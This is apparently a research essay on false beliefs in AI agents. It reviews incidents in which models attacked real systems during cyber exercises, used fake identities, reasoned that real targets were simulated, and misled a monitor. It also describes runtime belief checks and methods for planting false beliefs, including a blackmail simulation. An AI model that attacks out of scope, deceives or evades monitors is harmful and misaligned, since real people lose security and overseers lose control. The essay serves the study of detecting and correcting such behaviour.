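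The researchers took the compaction summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. The summary used the word "personas" for real people, so the notes that the model would work from already contained the false belief. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, and that the attack wouldn't lead to the hidden data. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate copies, the researchers asked it about the situation.

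With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Continuing meant preparing, attempting or completing an attack. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval roughly 3% to 31%).

Indifference alone doesn't seem to explain why the model continued. Even a model that cared only about the hidden data should have stopped if it believed the clarification that the attack wouldn't lead to that data. Perhaps it didn't believe the edited summary while it was acting. It may also have been following its earlier plan, since the summary still listed further steps of the attack.

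The strongest evidence for a motivated reading is how the model's answers changed during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the commands and their results without the reasoning text, and judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1. An honest mistake wouldn't normally become more frequent as evidence against it accumulates, and an indifferent model would have no reason to change its answers.

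They also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never have it attack a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument assumes the attack is allowed and infers from that who the maintainer is.

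All the invalid arguments favored a simulation, which Järviniemi and colleagues count as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so the model was defending a false conclusion, and anyone doing that is likely to need bad arguments, whatever their motive. We could learn more by giving the model similar evidence in a task where "simulated" is the inconvenient answer. If it then argued that the situation was real, motivated reasoning would be a much better explanation than a general tendency to suspect simulations.

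Like Mythos 5, five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. As in the studies of stated and revealed beliefs, the size of the mismatch depends on the question.

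Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and the UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Better training could explain this, but the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. If that suspicion stopped them, they might still attack when they don't suspect a test.

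### The research model: a conclusion that controlled the action

The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It ran tests and reasoned for about 50,000 tokens, then concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. It believed neighboring systems were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

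In July this ending seemed reassuring. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model stopped "on realizing that it was working in a real environment". Anthropic later reran the model from that point, with these results:

| Change before the model continued | Reruns that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
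| The company's name or other details looked fake | 0% |
| The reasoning began by saying that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| The reasoning began with a neutral statement | 14% |
| The reasoning began by saying that the target was real | 100% |

The original ending was therefore lucky, but how lucky depends on what would have happened later. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the attack would end within 200 actions in about two thirds of runs (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If Claude kept failing to notice in the same runs, those attacks might never end. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

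The neutral statement works as a placebo, so the effect of saying that the target was real is better measured from 14% than from 5.5%. The effect is still very large and is good evidence against indifference. But the researchers put the conclusion directly into the model's reasoning, so the experiment shows what the model does once it accepts that a target is real. The 5.5% is how often the company's name alone led it to stop.

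Claude's mistake was partly honest, because some evidence did point to a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast for a real connection. But separate instances of Claude judged that 66% of the evidence from its tests favored the real internet, while Claude had judged only 31% that way in its original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

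The model also had no way to quit the task. When Anthropic, in another experiment, offered a command for ending the exercise without a penalty if the environment had failed, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, but with unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, the model left those targets alone in every rerun but always went looking for others that might be simulated. This search gives it repeated chances to misclassify a real system.

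Claude's later admissions are less informative because the investigator's question had already accused it of explaining away the evidence. Claude conceded at least some bias in every answer, but as with the PocketOS confession, a model could agree with an accusation without knowing what caused its earlier behavior.

### Opus 4.7: an unexamined assumption about permission

Of the three models, Opus 4.7 came closest to acting on a false belief it never stated. In its reasoning, it correctly called the company's website real, and wrote that the site was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and its name matched. But it hardly ever mentioned permission. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of reruns.

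When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had authorization. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't. The first question about authorization may have created a belief the model hadn't held during the attack, or it may have brought out an assumption the model had never examined.

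Anthropic then varied the evidence about the two things separately:

| Addition to the transcript | Reruns that acted on the real system | Reruns that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

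The registration record made no clear difference, as we would expect if the model already thought the company was real. The authorization cues made a large difference, and Anthropic concludes that the model's actions seemed to depend on a belief that they were authorized.

A false belief about the company's role fits the results, but so does carelessness combined with obedience. A model that never considered permission would also stop when it read a prohibition. A better correction would state only the missing fact, for example that the company has no connection with the exercise, without forbidding anything. If the attacks then stopped, the false belief would be the better explanation.

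The model's own probabilities are also some evidence that it was careless. When asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. By the threshold rule, attacking at those odds makes sense only if harming an unrelated company is less than three times as bad as success is good. But the model was asked during the attack, so here too it may not have considered the question until then.

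### How the diagnoses compare

| | Honest mistake | Motivated reading | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Unlikely, because its stated belief moved away from the evidence | Well supported | Partial: realism cues didn't stop it, but an unambiguous statement stopped its original plan |
| Research model | Partial: it ran tests and some evidence was misleading | Likely, because separate instances read the same evidence differently | Unlikely: it stopped whenever its reasoning began by calling the target real |
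| Opus 4.7 | Possible for its assumption that the company had agreed to take part | Little direct evidence | Partial: it hardly considered permission but obeyed prohibitions |

The early version of Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.7. It never called its environment simulated or questioned its authorization, and 87% of its reasoning passages described the systems as related to the exercise. Anthropic hasn't published reruns of this model with corrected evidence, so the diagnosis relies mainly on what the model said, and that same reliance led to the error in July. But the model had tried to abandon the task eight times, which makes it less likely that it was determined to attack no matter what.

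Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how to weigh the model's account of its reasoning. The company has given the independent evaluator METR access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, initially for eight weeks. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### Where biased reasoning might come from

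Mythos 5 practiced many tasks in simulated environments during training. In about 0.025% of its training runs, it justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application wasn't real, and it was right about the websites. Anthropic suggests that models trained this way may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That would be a false general belief stored in the weights, and it could lead the model to form a new false belief in each real environment it encounters.

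This can't be the whole cause, because Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. Another factor may be that Mythos 5 wasn't trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had built such tasks but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

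Biased reasoning doesn't explain all of Mythos 5's aggression either. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored somewhat worse on this scale, but in simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, they took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Some of this difference may come from Mythos 5's greater ability to carry out an attack, and some from a greater willingness to take risks.

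The biased reasoning also misled another AI. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when it could see the reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the instructions, commands and results. A reviewer should therefore decide what the commands and results suggest before reading the model's explanation of them.

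## Checking an agent's beliefs against its environment during a run

A false belief about the world often leads to a false prediction, so we can catch some of these beliefs while the agent is still working. Before each command, the agent records what it expects to be true afterward. After the command, the software running the agent reads the real state and compares it with the prediction. If they differ, the software can stop the agent before its next command. This check requires no access to activations.

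### Reading back after a write

In the Gemini CLI case, the prediction after mkdir would have been that the new folder exists. A directory listing would have shown that it didn't, before Gemini moved anything. Even a check after the first move would have been early enough, because it would have found a file called "project" where the folder should have been, and no file had yet overwritten another.

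A read-back has to test an action's whole intended effect, not just whether something exists. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a condition for each action that does this. For a new invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount, because a half-finished write could pass a check for the row alone.

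The check returns true, false or unknown. It returns unknown when, for example, a request times out and the agent can't tell whether the server carried it out. An agent that assumes the request failed and tries again may send a customer the same message twice. The software therefore reads the state first and repeats the action only if the effect is definitely missing.

Reading back doesn't help with orders-2, because the agent correctly predicts that the volume will be gone. Its false belief is about what the volume was, and an irreversible action has to be checked for such errors before it runs. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action both before it runs and after the tool returns. The monitor also tracks which files the agent has viewed, which helps it spot commands that the agent issues blindly.

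Some checks before an action cover only the command itself. One such check, in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands but wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The command to delete orders-2 is valid, so it would pass. To catch that error, the software would have to check a fact that the deletion depends on, such as which machines are using the volume.

### Belief inertia

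A check also fails if the agent sees the result and ignores it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in simulated households that the agent explores through text. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a knife sees one on a countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere.

To follow such beliefs over time, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the model's logits for "yes" and "no", which are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the situation, so they asked each question again without any history and subtracted the result:

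β = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with the history − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without it

They multiplied β by 1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no. A positive result means the belief is correct, and a larger number means the model holds it more strongly.

Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2 with the history and by 3 without it. Then β is −1, so the history has pushed the model toward "no", although the model would still answer "yes". The correction removes a bias toward "yes", but it can also remove sensible background knowledge, such as the fact that fridges are usually closed.

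This method asks the model a question, so it measures a stated belief, whereas an activation probe reads the model's internal state. In 100 sampled cases, the answers agreed with the agent's next reasoning text 96% of the time when the text implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". This agreement is good, but the answers and the reasoning text are both statements, so comparing them doesn't test whether the answers match the agent's actions.

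The researchers then collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. Some of the agents had learned by imitating expert runs and others by reinforcement learning. They asked about the ignored fact at three moments:

| When they asked | What the agents believed |
|---|---|
| Before the action | No clear opinion |
| After the action, before its result | A strong belief, and a wrong one |
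| After the result | Slightly less wrong, but still wrong |

Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. The last row partly reflects how they chose the cases, since they selected agents whose reasoning ignored the result. The second row is more informative. Taking the action seems to create an expectation about its outcome that the agent keeps even after seeing the real one. A long history doesn't explain this, because 95% of the cases still showed the problem when the agent saw only its last two turns.

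The researchers also added a description of the true state to the history. The agents then answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. This correction test included a check on the belief, so it's reasonable evidence that the false beliefs were causing failures. But it had no placebo, and the description may have contained other facts that helped with the task.

### Estimate, verify, update

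In their remedy, the agent keeps a short written description of its situation and revises it at every turn. It estimates what its last action should have done, checks that estimate against what it observes, and updates the description. It then uses the new description to choose its next action.

They tested this on household tasks and simple science experiments. The average success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that they prompted but did not train, rose by about 3 percentage points. They also trained two small Qwen models with and without the three steps, and including the steps raised the average success rate by over 10 points. The largest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks, where the success rate of one imitation-trained model rose from 13.7% to 45.3%. Some of DeepSeek's gains are too small to mean much, such as an increase from 55.7% to 56.4% on 140 household tasks, which is one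 extra task.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from extra thinking alone. In one comparison, DeepSeek completed 49.8% of the household tasks with the three steps and 46.3% when it instead reflected on its progress several times, which used more text.

The "estimate" may not be a real prediction. Wang, Leong and colleagues say the agent makes it before processing the new observation, but their formula and prompts give the agent the observation first. The household prompt asks, "What did you expect to see? What did you actually see?" An agent could answer with an expectation that matches what it sees, and no mismatch would appear. Storing the prediction before running the command would be safer.

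*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's beliefs against its environment during a run. In one run, an agent holding a mug at a countertop tries to cool it with a fridge across the room. It predicts that the mug will become cool, reads "Nothing happens", and doesn't recover within its limit of 50 decisions. So a failed prediction isn't enough to correct an agent that doesn't work out which belief to change.

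After each surprise, their system forms hypotheses about how the environment works, sometimes several competing ones. A hypothesis can guide the agent only after later observations or deliberate experiments support it across different episodes and objects. In the mug task, the system had already learned that cooling works only at the open fridge, so the agent went there first and finished in ten decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 66% of the household tasks with this system and 43% with a version that made predictions but learned no rules from them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76% and 45%.

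The system can also drop a rule that stops being true. The researchers gave the agent a series of 40 small puzzles and, after the 20th, changed which key opened a door without telling it. In one version, the agent solved 78% of the puzzles before the change and 82% after it, because it discarded the old rule and tested a new one when the old key failed.

### Deciding what to check

An agent on a long job holds too many beliefs to check them all before every action. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied which ones to check when each check uses up a step that the agent could have spent on its task. Their score adds four numbers between 0 and 1:

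priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + uncertainty

The uncertainty is 1 minus the model's own confidence. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority score if that score is above a threshold and the agent has checks left.

In an example with invented numbers, the belief that orders-2 is a test copy scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 2.15 just before the deletion, and a belief about free space on another disk scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.6. The agent would check orders-2 first, even though it is almost certain that orders-2 is a test copy. If it chose by uncertainty alone, it would check the other disk first.

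Checking only the beliefs an agent is uncertain about misses the false beliefs it holds confidently. If an agent has ten false beliefs and is confident about six of them, this method can find at most four.

Song and Cai compared seven policies: never checking, checking at random, checking at fixed intervals, following the model's uncertainty, using the full score, adding a second call to the model to review the choice, and an ideal policy that knows which beliefs are wrong. The agent was GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. It worked in one simulated environment with tools that depend on each other and two with changing locations or routes. The table shows the share of beliefs that were correct at the end:

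| Environment | Policy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Full score: 43.1% | Fixed intervals: 31.3% |
| Locations and routes | Full score: 34.1% | Fixed intervals: 30.3% |
| Locations and routes | Own uncertainty: 30.3% | Fixed intervals: 30.7% |
| Locations and routes | Own uncertainty: 35.2% | Never checking: 38.7% |

Using the model's own uncertainty to decide when to check worked no better than checking on a fixed schedule, and in one comparison it did worse than not checking at all. The policy had two different results in the same kind of environment, which suggests that small differences here aren't reliable. Even with the full score, most of the agent's beliefs were wrong at the end.

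The gain in the tool environment is also hard to interpret, because Song and Cai counted no cases there in which the full-score policy's checks corrected a false belief. They attribute this to limitations in the scoring, but we still don't know how the policy produced its most impressive result. In the other environments, 73.5% of its checks corrected an error, compared with 55.0% of random checks.

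More accurate beliefs didn't always help the agent finish its task. When Song and Cai removed uncertainty from the score in the tool environment, the share of correct beliefs rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. One likely reason is that checks left fewer steps for the task. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to finish a task that needs 8 useful actions, and half of its actions other than checks are useful. With no checks, it can expect 10 useful actions, but with 8 checks it can expect only 6. An ordinary agent usually loses fewer steps than this to a few extra reads, and they are almost always worth it before an irreversible deletion.

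It may be best for the software running the agent to check automatically, rather than let the agent decide whether to check. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) used activation probes to predict whether a model needed a tool for a question. Most mismatches between needing a tool and using one arose when the model's internal state indicated that it needed a tool but it answered without one, or the reverse.

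### Stale records in memory

Many agents save notes for later tasks, and a note that was true when the agent wrote it can become false. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 100 real coding sessions and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. Each case was followed by a failed task, a correction from the user or an unsafe change. A language model proposed the cases, and the researchers checked the cited steps and their order, so 40 is a rough count.

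They then changed a single memory record in 150 coding tasks and kept everything else the same. The main agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Memory record | Correct and safe result | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

For example, a record might list a code branch as unprotected even though the project has since protected it. An agent that trusts the record overwrites the branch's history, while one that knows the branch is protected opens a request for review. Deleting the false record prevents most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still doesn't know that the branch is protected.

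StateWise runs when the agent proposes an action with outside effects. It removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the agent's decision depends on that record, so StateWise checks the record against the real environment or asks the developer. It then corrects the memory, has the agent make a new plan, and reviews that plan before the agent carries it out. This is much like the correction test, but it runs automatically and before the action can do damage.

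StateWise did better with a false record than the plain agent did with a correct one, so its benefit must come partly from the extra planning and checking, not only from correcting the record.

An agent reminded to refresh its information succeeded in 42.0% of cases, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. The reminded agent refreshed something in 105 of the 150 cases, but often that didn't fix the belief behind its plan.

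The correction also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything but the agent's memory after each task. When StateWise had a chance to repair the false record in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the false record remained. But these tests used simulated developers and only one planned defect at a time. StateWise also needs someone to specify which records can affect which actions and how to check them, which people may not have done for a belief like "a trailing number means a copy".

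### World models that predict in numbers

Some systems, such as robot planners, use a separate neural network as their world model. The network takes the current state and an action, and predicts the next state as a long list of numbers, so there is no text to read. A wrong prediction can look as ordinary as a right one. The planner feeds that prediction back into the network to predict the step after, so the error grows.

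We could check the world model's prediction against the real next state, but the planner may have acted by then. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to detect the error beforehand. They train a second network on real pairs of successive states. They add random noise to the later state, and the network learns which way to move the noisy version to make it a plausible successor to the earlier one. The training uses no examples of the world model's mistakes and no labels for which predictions are wrong.

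At run time, the network receives the current state z and the predicted next state ẑ. Its output s is a direction of correction, and the alarm score is its squared length:

D = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²

If the prediction needs a large correction, it is probably wrong. The state has a separate part for each patch of the image, so the network can also show which patches look wrong. Moving the prediction slightly in the direction of the correction should improve it.

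The researchers tested this in two simple navigation environments. To score the detector, they split the predictions at the median error and called the worse half incorrect. The detector rated a random incorrect prediction as more suspicious than a random correct one 80% of the time in the first environment and 69% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler statistical test managed 65% and 63%. The detector was also fairly good at finding the wrong patches. Corrections improved nearly every prediction but reduced the error by only 6.4% in the first environment and 3.0% in the second.

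They also checked whether the predicted change fit the action. This check did no better than chance (0.49), apparently because the world model uses the action to make its prediction, so even a wrong prediction tends to fit.

The main limitation is that the detector looks for implausible states, so it has little to detect when the world model predicts something that could have happened but didn't. A cloud account could plausibly contain a test copy called orders-2, so a similar detector would probably miss the false belief that orders-2 is a test copy.

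### How these checks fail

An agent can misread the result of a check, especially if the result looks complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail during 2,100 runs by four agents. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. When tools returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the tool returned a permission error, which is harder to mistake for data.

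A monitor that compared the agents' answers with the tools' output raised the share of correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the monitor recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. If half the rows are missing, the agent's wrong total will match the monitor's, so the monitor also needs an independent count of the rows.

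A faulty check can create a false belief. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. When an agent's initial answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

Checks also cover only what someone thought to include. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) describes how a user's agent moved bookmarks into a single table and deleted the original files. The user confirmed the number of deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with their sources. Everything matched, but the checks missed 196 web addresses.

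The state can also change after a check. Someone could connect orders-2 to the live shop between the agent's check and its deletion, so the agent should check as late as possible before deleting. Some systems also take time to show a change. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that a read straight after a successful write may return the old state, which could lead the agent to conclude that the write failed. Waiting and reading again helps in this case.

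An agent may write down one belief and act on another. After the three steps of estimating, verifying and updating, the agents in Wang, Leong and colleagues' study correctly answered questions about facts they had previously ignored. But they could have copied the answers from the description of the situation they had just written. The agents' higher success rates are better evidence that the descriptions affect what they do.

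In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) keep an agent's beliefs in a separate program that the agent can query before it acts. This improved the agents' performance when they couldn't see their whole environment, and it makes the beliefs easy to inspect. But the agent still has to query the program and use the answer, and the paper cites earlier work in which agents with a perfect simulator often failed to use it or misused its output. An investigator can apply the correction test to the written beliefs to find out whether they guide the agent's next command.

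## Measuring detection error with planted false beliefs

To measure how often a detector is wrong, we need cases where we already know what the model believes. Researchers can create such cases by planting a false belief in a model, then check whether the detector finds it. Failed runs can't provide these cases, because the agent's belief is what we are trying to find out.

### Three ways to plant a belief

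The easiest way to plant a false belief is to put the false claim in the prompt. Researchers can also edit the model's weights directly. AlphaEdit, for example, treats part of the network as a store that links subjects to facts, and it changes a link, such as the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. A third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true.

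Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared these methods, mostly on the model Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. They produced the synthetic documents in three steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model listed kinds of documents that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and came up with ideas for each kind.
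3. It wrote the documents, then criticized and revised them.

Llama was then trained on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80. The variety matters because a model trained only on paraphrases of the description could answer direct questions about the claim but applied it much less to related subjects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts and generates 75 kinds of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each kind, or 33,000 ideas in total.

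### How deeply the models believed

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, which they sorted by how plausible they were:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group in January 2025. The model has no knowledge that contradicts these.
- Events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
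- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The oven temperature also belongs here.

Slocum and colleagues then measured how deeply the model believed each claim. The first measure was generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. After planting the false oven temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and safety rules for commercial bakeries. They also asked it to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which they say depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot the ovens run. If the model had only memorized a sentence about cakes, there would be no reason to expect its estimate to reflect hotter ovens.

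The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text containing the planted claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. One planted claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. The prompted model gave the real result when asked what was wrong with a passage containing this claim. The model trained on documents disputed a minor detail of the resulting ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

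The third measure, internal representation, used a truth probe trained on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. Planting counted as successful if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false.

| Method | Model uses the claim in related tasks | Claim survives challenges | Truth probe reads the claim as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually, except for egregious claims | Often not | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |
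| Editing weights | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, except for egregious claims | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |

Extra reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs planted with documents. One answer from the model Qwen3 32B included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still gave 450°F as the final temperature. Researchers can also estimate how successfully a false claim can be planted before they try, using the probability that the original model gives to the false answer. That probability explained around 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

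Some of these scores may be too high. The researchers excluded answers that the judging language model marked as ambiguous, so a model that mostly avoided the subject could still score well. Beliefs in egregious claims also depended on the question. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. If a detector reports that this model believes the law, it isn't clear whether that is a success or a false alarm.

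The truth probe classified claims planted by prompting as true, even though the model often abandoned them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting hadn't changed the model's underlying beliefs. If they are right, a truth probe can indicate a false belief when the model is only acting as if it held one.

The most relevant test for agents involved a simulated web search. Planted beliefs weakened substantially when the search returned the true account. But false search results persuaded the original model about as easily, so the weakening may reflect how readily models accept search results rather than how shallow the planted beliefs were. Either way, an agent could lose its planted belief halfway through a run just by reading a file.

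### When a probe detects the planting

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the probe could learn from planted claims. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each. The probe recognized most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before.

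The probe may have detected traces of the planting, so its results aren't enough to conclude that the model represented the other claims as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted claim. When the researchers broke a probe of this kind into parts, some parts responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual.

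The planted true claims are the main check that the probe isn't just recognizing synthetic training, since a probe that did only that would wrongly flag them too. When the researchers left these claims out of the probe's training, it caught more of the planted falsehoods, so planting does leave some detectable trace. They also found that models brought up planted subjects in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, they mixed in the web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker, which teaches the model to raise the subject mainly when the marker is present. But to save computation, they left out the web pages when they planted the 40 claims for the stricter test.

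For the control to work, the documents about true claims and those about false claims must differ only in whether the claims are true. If only the documents about false claims stress how unexpected the claims are, the probe can separate the two groups by tone. Slocum and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, and they accept that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

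The false claims that the probe missed matter at least as much for finding silent false beliefs, because they suggest that a sincerely held false belief can be indistinguishable from knowledge in the activations, at least with a linear probe. We would expect this for the agent's belief about orders-2, since its training included nothing about that volume that could contradict the belief. We shouldn't expect a detector to recognize that a belief is false, so it has to report what the agent believes for someone to compare with the actual account.

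### Planting thousands of claims through the prompt

Synthetic documents require a new round of training for every claim or set of claims, which makes large tests slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that believes any claim between special tags in its prompt. Each training example consists of a tagged claim followed by a document that treats the claim as true. After training on enough claims, the model should also believe new tagged claims.

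A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3 8B did this 9% of the time before the training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were weaker under pressure than those planted by separate training. The larger Qwen3.6 27B acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

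Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded Qwen3 8B for using a claim without mentioning its source. The scores rose, but the researchers point out that the model may only have learned not to mention the source.

To get evidence that didn't depend on the model's answers, the researchers used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer were words like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false claim and 0.007 just after a true one. The model with tag training averaged 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one, so the researchers found no sign with this tool that the model was treating the claims as false. But the count didn't predict which claims this model would keep defending after two rebuttals (a correlation of 0.03).

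Planting can also create false beliefs that nobody intended. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were. The average was 34% in models with a single planted claim and 12% in the model with tag training. If a detector reported that one of these models believes in orrenite, we would count a false alarm, even though the model may have acquired that belief.

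The method has not yet been shown to work for claims about the model's own situation, the kind we would most like to plant in an agent. Sutradhar and Roger put Qwen3.6 27B in a simulation where it could blackmail an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with a tagged claim that the situation was real, and in 13 of 120 without one. The model rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the claim had little to change. They measured only the model's behavior here and don't say that it believed the claim.

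### Which difficulties carry over from lies to errors

Smith and colleagues had hoped to test deception detectors by training a known belief into a model and assuming the model held it. They concluded that researchers still have to check a planted belief in the same ways as any other. Most of the obstacles they describe also apply to detecting sincere errors.

A model may play along with a planted claim without believing it. In a test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Its answer included stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction, so calling the answer a lie would be questionable. Likewise, a model that plays along with a planted claim isn't mistaken. Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish role-play from belief by creating situations in which the false answer would cause real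 harm. Models told to pretend often dropped the claim, while models trained on documents that asserted it were much more likely to keep it if it was subtle or about an event before their training data ended.

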